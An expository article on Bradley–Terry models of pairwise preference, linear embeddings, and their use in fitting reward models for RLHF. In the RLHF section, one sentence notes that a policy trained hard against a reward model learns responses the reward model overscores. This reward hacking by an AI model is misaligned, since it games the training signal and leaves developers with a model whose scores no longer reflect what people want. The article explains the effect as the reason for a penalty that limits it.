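# Bradley–Terry preference models with linear embeddings: learning scores from human comparisons

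## Background on comparisons, scores and embeddings

The Bradley–Terry model is a statistical model of choices between two things. It gives each thing a numerical score and turns the difference between two scores into the probability that someone prefers the first thing to the second. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, list chess, wine tasting, journal citations, font selection and the development of large language models among its uses. In language model development, it turns people's opinions of a model's answers into a training signal.

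The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives two possible chatbot replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. The blunt reply tells the user to practise a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The warm reply first acknowledges the stress, then suggests a single practice run and picking one or two points for the audience to remember. Neither reply is factually wrong, but many people will like one of them better.

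If the warm reply has a score of 2 and the blunt reply a score of 1, the model applies the sigmoid function, σ(t) = 1/(1+exp(−t)), to the difference of 1. The sigmoid turns any number into a probability, here 0.73, so the warm reply should win about 73 of every 100 such comparisons. Equal scores give 0.50 and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73 because the probability depends only on the difference, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

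In symbols, let x be the context, which is whatever stays fixed while someone compares (here the user's message). Let y and y' be the two items, or responses if a language model wrote them, and let r(x,y) be the score of y in context x, which people who train language models also call its reward. The model is then

P(y preferred to y' in context x) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y')).

### Why people compare instead of grading

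An alternative to comparisons is to ask people for scores directly. A grade between 0 and 100 can take about a hundred values, while a choice between two items carries one bit of information. Grades also seem to contain the comparisons, since anyone who grades two items implicitly ranks them. The data processing inequality implies that keeping only the order of the grades cannot improve an estimate.

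Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested whether this argument applies to people. They ran seven experiments, each with 100 subjects, on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Some subjects, chosen at random, entered a number for every question. The others saw the same questions in pairs and picked the item with the larger number. The researchers then converted the first group's numbers into comparisons and counted errors in both groups.

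| Task | Error when comparing | Error when grading, converted to comparisons | Median time comparing | Median time grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
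| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing produced fewer errors in all seven tasks. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply here because people do not compare two things by grading each one and subtracting. A direct comparison is therefore new data, not a degraded copy of the grades. Like preference judgments, the tagline and search-result tasks have no correct answers, so "error" there means disagreement between subjects, and comparing reduced it by only 2 and 5 percentage points. Part of the time saving presumably comes from subjects giving one answer per pair instead of two.

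Comparisons also remove a calibration problem. Some graders are harsh, some are generous, and some change their standards over an afternoon, but a grader's harshness doesn't stop them from picking the better of two images. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, annotators' average grades ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their grades at the extremes of 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. Agreement was somewhat higher for comparisons, where the rank correlation between an annotator and the group ranged from 0.78 to 0.92, than for grades, where it ranged from 0.71 to 0.87. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of computer-generated gestures that accompany speech, found a larger gap, with a reliability of 0.77 for comparisons and 0.62 for ratings. Its participants also finished each page about six seconds sooner when comparing.

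Comparisons are not always better than direct scores. Shah and colleagues showed mathematically that comparisons give the smaller final error only if their noise is low enough to make up for the missing information. They recommend trying both methods on a few items with known answers, which is hard to do for matters of taste. Comparisons also don't measure absolute quality. Lambert points out that the winning response may be only the less incorrect of two bad ones.

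People are not very consistent even when they compare. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged pairs of chatbot responses again after three days and preferred the same response as before in 68% of 75 comparisons. They did so in 73.9% of the comparisons where they had first called one response much better, and in 58.6% of those where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but this pattern would be expected if choices are partly random and become less so as the gap in quality grows, in which case a model of them has to output probabilities.

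### From chess players to features

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone set out to measure qualities that have no physical measure, such as the excellence of handwriting. He assumed that a specimen's impression on a judge varies from one occasion to the next around a most common value, which he took as the specimen's place on the scale. In his simplest case, the impressions vary independently and follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation. The proportion of judgments favouring one specimen over another then determines the distance between them. For example, if 73% of judgments favour one specimen, the two are about 0.87 standard deviations apart. Thurstone also extended the method from one judge to a group, which he considered safe if the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against" particular features.

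The mathematician Ernst Zermelo studied the problem in chess, in a paper cited as either 1928 or 1929. In many tournaments the players do not all meet equally often, so a plain count of wins can mislead. Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928* explains Zermelo's solution, in which each player has a positive strength u and player A beats player B with probability u_A/(u_A + u_B). A player of strength 3 therefore beats a player of strength 1 three times in four. If each player's score is the logarithm of their strength, this is exactly the sigmoid formula above. Thurstone's bell curves give a slightly different S-shaped curve because they assume a different form of random noise, but Hamilton and colleagues note that the two fitted models are usually very similar.

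Zermelo then looked for the strengths that made the actual results most probable, and applied the method to the New York tournament of 1924. He had to deal with the case of a player who wins every game, which is still a difficulty today. Raising that player's strength always makes the results more probable, so no finite estimate exists. His iterative procedure for finding the strengths converges, but slowly, and mathematicians are still studying faster variants, as in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley--Terry model* (2026).

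Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the same model in 1952, and it is usually named after them. Neither they nor Arpad Elo, whose chess ratings use the same formula, cited Zermelo, and Glickman thinks they may not have known of his paper. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the model from a general principle of choice. His Choice Axiom implies that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. If that holds, every option has a strength, and people choose each option from any set with a probability proportional to its strength. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model, so some authors add Luce's name to it.

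All of these models give each item a free score, estimated from that item's own comparisons. This suits a tournament, where the list of players is fixed, but it can't score an item that nobody has compared yet.

Economists needed to predict choices among options that did not exist. In Access Magazine, Daniel McFadden recalls drawing on Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak to make the probability of a choice depend on attributes of the options, such as their cost. This approach, called discrete-choice analysis, helped predict how many people would use public transport, according to the Nobel Prize's page *Daniel L. McFadden*. A planner who knows how much weight travellers put on cost and journey time can compute a score for a railway line before anyone has ridden it. A. Springall applied the same idea to the Bradley–Terry model by making the logarithm of an item's strength a weighted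 sum of measured features, as described in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' article *Bradley Terry model*. The unknowns are then the weights, which may be far fewer than the items.

### Embeddings, likelihood and the loss

Almost every answer from a language model is a text that nobody has compared before, so its score has to be computed from features. The features are an embedding φ(x,y), a vector of d numbers that describes the item y in its context x. A linear score r(x,y) = θ·φ(x,y) multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results, where the vector θ holds the d weights.

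Suppose an embedding has only two coordinates, warmth and length. Let the warm reply have the embedding (0.8, 0.5) and the blunt reply (0.2, 0.3), and let θ be (2, −1), so that warmth raises a reply's score and length lowers it. The scores are 1.1 and 0.1, the difference is 1, and the probability is 0.73, as before. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, most of which have no convenient name. A neural network computes them from the prompt and the response together, so the same response has a different embedding after a different prompt.

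The developer estimates θ from a list of comparisons, each with a winner and a loser. For any candidate θ, the model assigns a probability to each observed outcome. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood of θ, provided that the choices are independent once the scores are fixed. Maximum likelihood estimation, which Zermelo also used, chooses the θ that maximizes this product. If there is only one pair of replies and 73 of 100 judges choose the warm one, the estimated score difference is log(73/27), just under 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73. With thousands of different pairs, no θ will match every observed proportion, so the method chooses the one with the best overall fit.

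In practice one takes the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and reverses the sign, so that the task becomes making a loss small. The loss for one comparison is

−log σ(score of winner − score of loser).

The loss is 0.31 if the winner's score was ahead by 1, 0.69 if the scores were equal, and 2.13 if the winner was behind by 2. Training on a comparison raises the winner's score relative to the loser's, with a strength equal to the probability the model assigned to the wrong outcome. A confident mistake therefore has a much larger effect than a pair the model already predicts correctly with 88% confidence. Lambert gives this loss as the standard one for fitting scores to preferences between language-model responses.

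### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) brought these models into AI development. Developers start with a language model that already follows instructions, have it write several responses to each of many prompts, and ask people to choose the response they prefer. They then use the loss above to fit a reward model, a second network that scores any response to any prompt. Finally, they train the language model itself. In this role it is called the policy, which means the rule that gives each possible response its probability in a context. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy trained hard to score well will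 learn to produce responses that the reward model scores too highly.

Lambert traces the modern form of the procedure to 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues had people choose between clips of Atari games. OpenAI and others had applied it to language models by 2019, and it became famous with ChatGPT. It is now one of several stages of training. Developers also train models on problems whose answers a program can check. AI systems now make many of the comparisons that people used to make, and these go into the same formula. The leading laboratories have not made public how they divide that work between people and AI systems.

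The model raises three questions. The first is what the formula assumes about the people making the comparisons, since it cannot represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The second is how many comparisons are needed to learn the weights, and between which items. The third concerns realizability, the assumption that some choice of weights gives the true preference probabilities. This assumption can fail because the embedding omits something people care about or because people disagree with each other. Maximum likelihood will then usually still produce a full set of scores, but it is not obvious what those scores measure.

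## What a sigmoid of score differences assumes

Many curves rise from 0 to 1, so choosing the sigmoid in particular needs a justification. One approach is to add random noise to the scores, as Thurstone did. Another, due to Luce, uses no noise and starts from a rule about choices from sets of options.

### Noise added to the scores

Let a judge's impression of y be r(x,y) + ε, where ε is random noise, and the impression of y' be r(x,y') + ε', with the second noise drawn independently from the same distribution. The judge picks the reply that makes the stronger impression. Economists call this a random-utility model. The judge picks y whenever

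ε' − ε < r(x,y) − r(x,y'),

so the probability of picking y is the probability that the difference of the two noises falls below the difference of the two scores.

Now let the noise follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail, in which a value falls below t with probability exp(−exp(−t)). Write t for the score difference. If ε happens to equal e, then ε' − ε is below t when ε' is below t + e, which has probability exp(−s·exp(−t)), where s stands for exp(−e). When e follows the Gumbel distribution, s is positive with density exp(−s). Averaging over s gives

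∫₀^∞ exp(−s·exp(−t))·exp(−s) ds = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) = σ(t).

The difference of two Gumbel noises follows the logistic distribution, whose cumulative distribution function is the sigmoid, so the probability of picking y over y' is σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y')).

Pairwise comparisons don't require annotators' impressions to follow a Gumbel distribution, because only the distribution of the difference matters. This helps, since Gumbel impressions are hard to believe in. Yellott (1977) proved in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* that other noise distributions, which he found "not at all appealing", also have logistic differences. If people also choose among three items, the Gumbel distribution is the only possibility. For other kinds of noise, three-item choices don't always identify the distribution. In a later note, Yellott constructed two different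 types of noise that give identical predictions for every choice among three items.

In Thurstone's model, the noise on each score is normal, so the difference between two noise terms is normal instead of logistic. Suppose A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time. The sigmoid predicts that A beats C 88% of the time, and the normal curve predicts 89%. Exponential noise predicts 86%. So does a model that the biologist Richard Dawkins proposed in 1969, in which each option has a threshold that a fluctuating level of excitation must exceed. Yellott reports that all three models fit Dawkins's own comparison data very well. Their predictions differ more for lopsided pairs. For items five such steps apart instead of two, the weaker item should win about 1 comparison in 150 under the sigmoid and 1 in 960 under the normal curve, but it takes a great many comparisons to distinguish those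 rates.

### Luce's axiom

Let P_S(a) be the probability that someone chooses a from a menu S. Luce's axiom, also known as independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the ratio P_S(a)/P_S(b) to be the same for every menu that contains both a and b. Let v(a) = P_T(a), where T is the menu of all the options. If no probability is 0 or 1, the ratio on the menu {a, b} must then be v(a)/v(b). The two probabilities on that menu sum to 1, so a wins with probability v(a)/(v(a) + v(b)), which is Zermelo's formula with v as the strength.

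The usual objection to the axiom comes from the economist Gérard Debreu, and *The physics of (ir)rational choice* (2019) retells it. A listener slightly prefers a Debussy recording to a Beethoven recording, choosing it 55% of the time. A shop then adds a second, equally appealing recording of the Beethoven under another conductor. The axiom implies odds of 55 to 45 to 45, so the listener should now choose the Debussy only 38% of the time. But one would expect the two Beethoven recordings to split the Beethoven's 45% and leave the Debussy near 55%.

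Yellott found a weaker condition that leads to the same conclusion. Someone who chooses from a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk should choose coffee just as often when the menu has k identical cups of coffee, k of tea and k glasses of milk. If every drink gets its own independent noise, only Gumbel noise satisfies this condition. The best of k Gumbel impressions is again a Gumbel impression, shifted up by log k, and the shift is the same for all three drinks. The result depends on the odd assumption that identical drinks get independent noise. That assumption also explains the Debussy result, where only one option was duplicated.

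### Log-odds add along chains

The log-odds of a preference are log(p/(1−p)), where p is its probability. In the Bradley–Terry model they equal the score difference, and differences add:

log-odds(A over C) = log-odds(A over B) + log-odds(B over C).

If A beats B with log-odds 0.5 (a 62% win rate) and B beats C with log-odds 1.5 (82%), then under the model A must beat C with log-odds 2 (88%). Ten items form 45 pairs, but nine score differences determine all 45 win probabilities. The model can therefore predict pairs that nobody has compared, but those predictions can be wrong if people's preferences don't add up this way.

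Additivity implies a weaker property called strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at a rate no lower than the higher of those two, so the model cannot represent a preference cycle. Any other increasing curve applied to score differences, including Thurstone's, also implies strong stochastic transitivity, so evidence against this property is evidence against all of these models.

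### What comparisons cannot determine

Only score differences affect the probabilities, and annotators only compare replies to the same prompt. The scores for each prompt can therefore shift by a different arbitrary amount without changing these probabilities. If a reward model gives 3 to an answer about tax and 1 to an answer about gardening, the comparisons alone don't show that the tax answer is better.

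The scale of the scores is also partly a convention. If every score and every noise term is multiplied by ten, the same reply still wins each comparison. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives the preference probability as σ(μ/s) when the score difference has mean μ and logistic noise of scale s. A gap of 1 with noise of scale 1 and a gap of 5 with noise of scale 5 therefore both give 73%. The Bradley–Terry model sets s to 1, so it measures quality in units of the noise scale.

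This matters when the noise varies. Suppose careful annotators prefer one reply to another 88% of the time, and hurried annotators, whose noise is twice as large, prefer it 73% of the time. A developer who fits the two groups separately will find a score gap of 2 for the careful group and 1 for the hurried group, although the replies are the same. Fitting a single model to all the comparisons assumes that the noise scale s is the same for every annotator, every prompt and every pair of replies.

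### Paris, Paris plus a dollar, and Rome

A well-known example shows how badly the last of these can fail. Someone can't decide between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome, and picks each half the time. If the Paris trip comes with an extra dollar, they still pick each about half the time, because a dollar barely affects that decision. But when choosing between the two Paris trips, they take the one with the extra dollar about 99% of the time.

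Log-odds don't add in this example. If they did, the log-odds of 4.6 for Paris plus a dollar over Paris and 0 for Paris over Rome would sum to 4.6, and people would choose Paris plus a dollar over Rome 99% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the same 99%, so replacing the sigmoid with another curve doesn't help. Simple scalability, a much looser assumption, also fails. It holds that the probability of a choice is some function of the two options' separate values, and the psychologist Paul Slovic noted that most theories of choice assume it. Under this assumption, if Paris and Rome tie, their values are equal, and any third option should do equally well against both.

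In the random-utility model, the mistake is to assume that the noise is independent across items. Whatever makes Paris appealing today makes Paris plus a dollar equally appealing, so most of the noise cancels when someone compares the two. Correlated noise causes errors when some pairs share more of it than others. Yellott showed for Thurstone's model that if all the items share the same noise component, it cancels in every comparison and the predictions don't change.

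Language-model responses can easily have this structure. Suppose annotators compare three answers, seeing each pair equally often: an original, a copy of it with one typo, and a different answer that people like exactly as much as the original. Maximum likelihood then scores the original about 1.5 higher than the copy and puts the different answer halfway between them.

| Pair | How often annotators prefer the first | What the fitted model predicts |
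|---|---|---|
| Clean answer, copy with typo | 99% | 81% |
| Clean answer, different answer | 50% | 68% |
| Different answer, copy with typo | 50% | 68% |

The fitted order is reasonable, but all three probabilities are wrong, and the fitted effect of a typo is much too large when the answer containing it is compared with a different answer. A richer embedding would not help, because the calculation already lets each answer have any score.

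One natural fix is to divide the score difference by a measure of how different the two options are. He and Natenzon (2023) studied these models, which they call moderate utility models. Suppose Paris and Rome have equal utility and the dollar adds 0.01. If the distance between the two Paris trips is 0.002 and the distance from either to Rome is 1, the ratios are 5 and 0.01. After the sigmoid, Paris with the dollar beats Paris without it 99% of the time, but beats Rome just over 50% of the time. He and Natenzon proved that these models have one testable implication, moderate transitivity. Roughly, if A beats B and B beats C, A must beat C at least as often as the lower of the two rates. This condition allows the Paris case but rules out cycles. These models require estimating a second function, the distance between every pair of responses, whereas a standard reward model outputs one number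 per response.

Each person's choices may also fit the Bradley–Terry model even though the group's combined choices do not. If half of a group strongly prefers Paris, half strongly prefers Rome, and everyone likes an extra dollar, the group's combined choices show the pattern above. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) makes a similar point about larger menus, where combining different people's choices can produce reversals even if each person satisfies simple scalability. Asking the same person repeatedly could distinguish the two explanations, because someone who is torn will switch between Paris and Rome, while someone with a strong preference will keep giving the same answer.

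### Ties

The model has no outcome for "about the same", so developers must discard ties or force a choice. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a widely used training set. GPT-4 gave the same quality score to two short answers about the ballet dancer Ninette de Valois, which differ mainly in wording and format, yet the data lists one as the winner. Training on that pair pushes their scores apart for no good reason.

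Guo and colleagues adapt Rao and Kupper's 1967 solution, in which a reply must be ahead by a margin α to win. If the score difference is d, the first reply wins with probability σ(d − α), the second wins with probability σ(−d − α), and otherwise they tie. If α is 0.5, two replies with equal scores tie 24% of the time, and replies whose scores differ by 1 tie 20% of the time. A recorded tie pulls the two scores together during training and has no effect once they are equal. In tests on two language models with seven and eight billion parameters, Guo and colleagues found that allowing ties predicted preferences better than leaving them out. Allowing ties doesn't solve the Paris problem, because the probability of a tie still depends only on the score difference.

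### When the curve is unknown

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, replaces the sigmoid with an unknown curve F that never decreases, so the preference probability is F(r(x,y) − r(x,y')). Economists have studied such models since the 1970s, usually to estimate the weights in a utility function. Kallus instead aims to find the policy with the highest average score among those within a fixed distance of a reference policy π_ref, such as the language model before this stage of training.

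If the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, the best policy π* is proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β), where the permitted distance determines the positive number β. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x,y) = β·log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + c(x),

where c(x) depends only on the context. In a comparison c(x) cancels, and the unknown curve can absorb β. The preference probability therefore depends on the prompt and the two responses through a single number, the difference between two log-ratios. Statisticians call this a single-index model. A developer can fit the policy to the comparisons directly, provided that the class of policies under consideration contains π*.

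Even with a free curve, comparisons determine the scores up to one positive factor and a shift in each context, provided that each context has at least three possible responses and the compared pairs are varied enough. This is because score differences must add up. If A is 1 ahead of B and B is 1 ahead of C, then A is 2 ahead of C. A developer could try cubing these gaps and bending the curve to compensate, but the gaps would become 1, 1 and 8, and no three scores have those gaps. Under the conditions above, the only stretching that keeps the sums right is multiplication by a constant. This is enough to determine the policy, because the permitted distance fixes the factor.

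Kallus offers three ways to do the fitting. The first finds the best-fitting increasing curve for each candidate policy and keeps the policy with the highest likelihood. It converges to the right answer, but Kallus has no guarantee of how fast. The second estimates the curve by smooth regression. A policy and its exact opposite fit equally well under this method, so the developer has to check the sign afterwards. The third, a ranking method, searches for scores that give larger score differences in comparisons the first response won than in those it lost. This avoids estimating the curve but can need far more data. For one class of flexible models, the guaranteed error shrinks with the number of comparisons n roughly as n^(−1/4) for the regression method and n^(−1/12) for the ranking method. Halving the bound takes about 16 times as much data with regression and about 4,000 times as much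 with ranking.

In a simulation with 1,000 comparisons per run, Kallus varied the true curve from a sigmoid to one where simulated judges were close to guessing until the gap was large, picking the better response 56% of the time at a gap of 1 and 94% at a gap of 2. All the methods did well when the curve was a sigmoid. As it moved away from one, results worsened for direct preference optimization, a common method that fits a policy to comparisons using the sigmoid. The regression method did best throughout. A test with a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, gave similar results, except that the regression method was unstable and a version of the ranking method was the steadiest. That test had only four repetitions, and a reward model supplied the true scores, so it shows how assuming the wrong curve can affect results, but not whether human annotators' choices depart from a sigmoid.

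A free curve also doesn't solve the Paris problem, since the same curve still applies to every pair. Kallus discusses a weaker assumption that would allow the Paris case: the curve can differ from pair to pair as long as equal scores always mean 50%. Comparisons then show which response has the higher score but not by how much, which is generally too little to determine the best policy. Linear scores are an exception, because knowing which response scores higher in enough different pairs can determine θ up to a positive factor. However, the error of the basic estimator shrinks only as n^(−1/3), so making it ten times more accurate takes 1,000 times as many comparisons instead of the usual 100.

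## Scores that are linear in a context-dependent embedding

A linear score r(x,y) = θ·φ(x,y) uses the same d weights for every item in every context. Putting it into the Bradley–Terry formula gives

P(y preferred to y' in context x) = σ(θ·φ(x,y) − θ·φ(x,y')) = σ(θ·(φ(x,y) − φ(x,y'))).

The probability depends on the two embeddings only through their difference. The model is a logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a list of numbers. Here it predicts whether the first item wins from the d coordinates of the difference. A developer can therefore estimate θ with ordinary software, and because the loss is convex, any minimum the software finds is the lowest possible.

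Ordinary logistic regression adds a constant, the intercept, to the weighted sum. The preference model has no intercept, because swapping the two items must turn a probability p into 1 − p. Swapping reverses the sign of the difference but would leave an intercept unchanged. With an intercept of 0.2, a response would beat an identical copy of itself 55% of the time just by coming first. If annotators favour whichever answer they see first, the developer can make position a coordinate of the embedding, with the value 1 for the first answer and 0 for the second.

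For example, let three items have embeddings φ(A) = (2,1), φ(B) = (1,1) and φ(C) = (0,0), and let θ be (0.5, 1). The scores are then 2, 1.5 and 0.

| Pair | Embedding difference | Score difference | Probability that the first wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | (1,0) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| B and C | (1,1) | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| A and C | (2,1) | 2 | 0.88 |

Suppose a developer doesn't know θ and collects a very large number of comparisons between A and B. A wins 62% of them, so the log-odds are 0.5 and the first weight must be 0.5. These comparisons don't constrain the second weight, because A and B have the same second coordinate. Comparisons between B and C give log-odds of 1.5, which is the sum of the two weights, so the second weight is 1. Comparisons between A and C would then reduce the noise and provide a check on the model, but they wouldn't determine anything new, because the embedding difference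 between A and C is the sum of the other two differences.

*Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (Bower and Balzano, 2020) gives the general rule that the preference probabilities determine θ if and only if the embedding differences span the whole d-dimensional space. When they don't, the data still determine the prediction for a new pair if its difference is a weighted sum of differences that people have already judged. For example, the comparisons between A and B are enough to predict the result for items at (5,3) and (4,3), because both pairs differ by (1,0).

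Some theoretical work assumes that this problem doesn't arise. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) assumes that for every direction in the embedding space, some context has a pair of responses whose embeddings differ in that direction, so choosing a question amounts to choosing a direction. Developers have less freedom because they can only compare texts that a person or a model has already written.

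### Features of the context cancel

A coordinate of the embedding may depend only on the context, as prompt length does. It has the same value for both responses, so it cancels in the difference between their scores, and comparisons can't determine its weight. For the same reason, adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change the preference probabilities, as Zhao (2026) proves in *From Approximation to Emergence*.

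Adding a coordinate that records only whether the user is distressed doesn't change the predictions, because it has the same value for both responses. Distress can affect the predictions only through an interaction with the response. Let the embedding be (warmth, warmth × distress), where distress is 0 or 1, and let the weights be 0.2 and 2. Suppose again that the warm reply has a warmth of 0.8 and the blunt reply 0.2. For a calm user the score difference is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so the warm reply wins 53% of the time. For a distressed user it is 2.2 × 0.6 = 1.32, so the warm reply wins 79% of the time. A neural network that takes the prompt and response together as input can compute such interactions, while many recommender systems build them in by multiplying coordinates of a user vector by coordinates of an item vector.

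To learn the weights of context-only features, a developer needs data that link different contexts. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) notes that its theory extends easily to comparisons between responses to different prompts. Ratings can also link contexts. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) treats a rating as a comparison between the item and an imaginary item, whose score is a threshold estimated along with θ. A favourable rating means that the item won that comparison. If the same threshold applies to items from different contexts, a context-only coordinate no longer cancels. The shared threshold also gives the scores a meaningful zero point, which comparisons within a prompt can't do.

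### One-hot embeddings give back the free scores

The classical model, with one free score per item, is a special case of the linear one. If there are n items, item i has the one-hot embedding e_i, a list of n numbers with a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. The product θ·e_i is the i-th weight, so the weights are the scores. In a match between the first and third of four players, the embedding difference is (1, 0, −1, 0). *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses this construction to describe the classical model as logistic regression.

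The coordinates of every such difference sum to zero, so the differences span at most n − 1 dimensions. The missing dimension corresponds to shifting all the scores by the same amount. Statisticians usually remove this freedom by setting one score to zero or making the scores sum to zero. The differences span all n − 1 dimensions exactly when a chain of comparisons links every pair of items. For example, if teams from two leagues never play each other, more games within each league won't show which league is stronger.

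Zhu and colleagues take φ(x,y) from a language model with its last layer removed. They also require the weights to sum to zero so that θ is identifiable. With one-hot embeddings, this requirement does not restrict the preference probabilities the model can represent. In the three-item example, however, it would exclude the true weights, which sum to 1.5, even though the comparisons already determine them. Adding a coordinate that equals 1 for every item avoids this problem, because its weight cancels in score differences and can take whatever value makes the sum zero.

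When scores depend on context, a one-hot encoding needs a separate weight for every prompt-response pair. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues, 2025) points out that the number of weights then grows exponentially with the length of the texts, and that a high score for one response has no effect on the score of a nearly identical one.

A compromise is to make each item's score the sum of a free term and a weighted sum of its features. *Uncertainty Quantification of MLE for Entity Ranking with Covariates* (2022) studies this model, which has more unknowns than comparisons can determine. In tennis, for example, one could raise the weight on height and lower each player's free term in proportion to their height without changing any prediction. The paper removes this ambiguity by requiring the free terms to be orthogonal to the features. The features then account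 for as much of the scores as they can, and the free terms contain the rest.

Features that change from one comparison to the next are easier to separate from free terms. The standard example is home advantage, a coordinate that is 1 for the host and 0 for the visitor. If two teams meet only at one team's ground, that team's wins could come from strength or from playing at home. The data can distinguish the two once the venue varies. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) gives the general condition for n + 1 items and p features, using a table with a row for each comparison that lists who met whom and the feature differences. With one free term set to zero, the free terms and the feature weights are identifiable if this table has rank n + p.

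Home advantage also shows that the model rules out cycles only within a context. Suppose three equally strong teams play each other, and home advantage adds 0.4 to the host's score. If A hosts B, B hosts C, and C hosts A, each host wins 60% of the time, so the favorites form a cycle. The model allows this because the venue is part of the context, and the three matches have different venues. On neutral ground, every match would be even.

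### Features that depend on the pair

An embedding φ(x,y) can depend on the context but not on the item that y is compared with. Bower and Balzano drop this restriction. They start from the idea, common in psychology, that people comparing two items attend to the features that stand out and ignore the rest. In their salient-feature model, a rule selects some coordinates for each pair, and only those count towards the difference. One such rule keeps the t coordinates on which the two items differ most.

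If the rule for which coordinates count is known in advance, estimating θ is still logistic regression with a convex loss. But those coordinates depend on the opponent, so an item no longer has a single score, and cycles are possible. For example, suppose the embeddings are A = (2,1,0), B = (0,2,1) and C = (1,0,2), with all three weights equal to 1. Each item has a total of 3, so the ordinary linear model predicts 50% for every pair. If only the coordinate with the largest difference counts, A beats B 88% of the time because it is ahead by 2 on the first coordinate. B is ahead of C by 2 on the second coordinate, and C is ahead of A by 2 on the third, so B beats C and C beats A 88% of the time too.

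Bower and Balzano's main evidence is data that Kaufman and colleagues collected in 2017 by asking people which of two US legislative districts had the more compact shape. One district beat a second in 100% of comparisons, and the second beat a third in 67%, but the first beat the third in only 70%. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, so the Bradley–Terry model can't reproduce it, whatever features it uses. Bower and Balzano suggest that the first district differs from the other two in one obvious way, how non-convex its shape is, whereas the second and third look so alike that people have to weigh all the features. Of the 48 triples they could check, 17 violated strong stochastic transitivity, but only 3 violated the moderate version and none formed a cycle. The data are therefore evidence that some pairs are harder to compare than others, as with Paris and Rome, but not that a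 model needs to allow cycles.

The salient-feature model improved prediction on one of two datasets. Bower and Balzano trained it on 5,150 comparisons covering 94 pairs of districts, with 27 features per district, and compared the resulting order with people's rankings of larger sets. Over seven test sets, its average rank correlation ranged from 0.14 to 0.60, compared with 0.06 to 0.45 for the ordinary linear model, and was higher in six of the seven. On the second dataset, in which people compared pictures of shoes, the two models' accuracies were within two percentage points of each other on all eight tasks, so attention to salient features seems to matter only for some judgments.

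### Scores for items that nobody has compared

The main benefit of a linear score is that it can be computed for items that have never appeared in a comparison. In the three-item example, a new item D with the embedding (3, −1) has a score of 0.5, so the model predicts that A beats D 82% of the time and that D beats C 62% of the time. A model with free scores and the usual prior centred on zero would give D a score of zero.

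*Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) measured the benefit in simulations. One simulation generated 25 items whose true scores combined a free term with a weighted sum of random features, drew 500 comparisons, and was repeated 100 times. A model with only free terms did well when there were few features, and a model with only features did well when there were many. The model with both was the most accurate. In another simulation, with 20 items in 10 categories and 1,000 repetitions, including the categories greatly reduced the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy. These conditions were favourable because the simulated scores came from the same features that the model used, so the results don't show what happens when the features leave something out.

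### How praise can lower a score

Because items share weights, training on a comparison can lower the preferred item's score. The same paper illustrates this with three embeddings: a = (1,0), b = (2,0) and c = (0,1). Suppose a user prefers a to b. The embedding difference is (−1, 0), so training lowers the first weight. a's score equals that weight, so it falls too.

Suppose θ starts at (0.4, 0.3), which gives a, b and c scores of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.3. One training step of size 1 on this comparison lowers the first weight to about −0.2, and the scores become −0.2, −0.4 and 0.3. The difference between a's and b's scores has moved in the right direction, because b's score fell twice as far. But the predicted probability that a beats c has dropped from 52% to 38%, even though the comparison didn't involve c. Only score differences affect the predictions, so the fall in a's score wouldn't reduce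 any of its predicted win probabilities if every other score fell at least as much.

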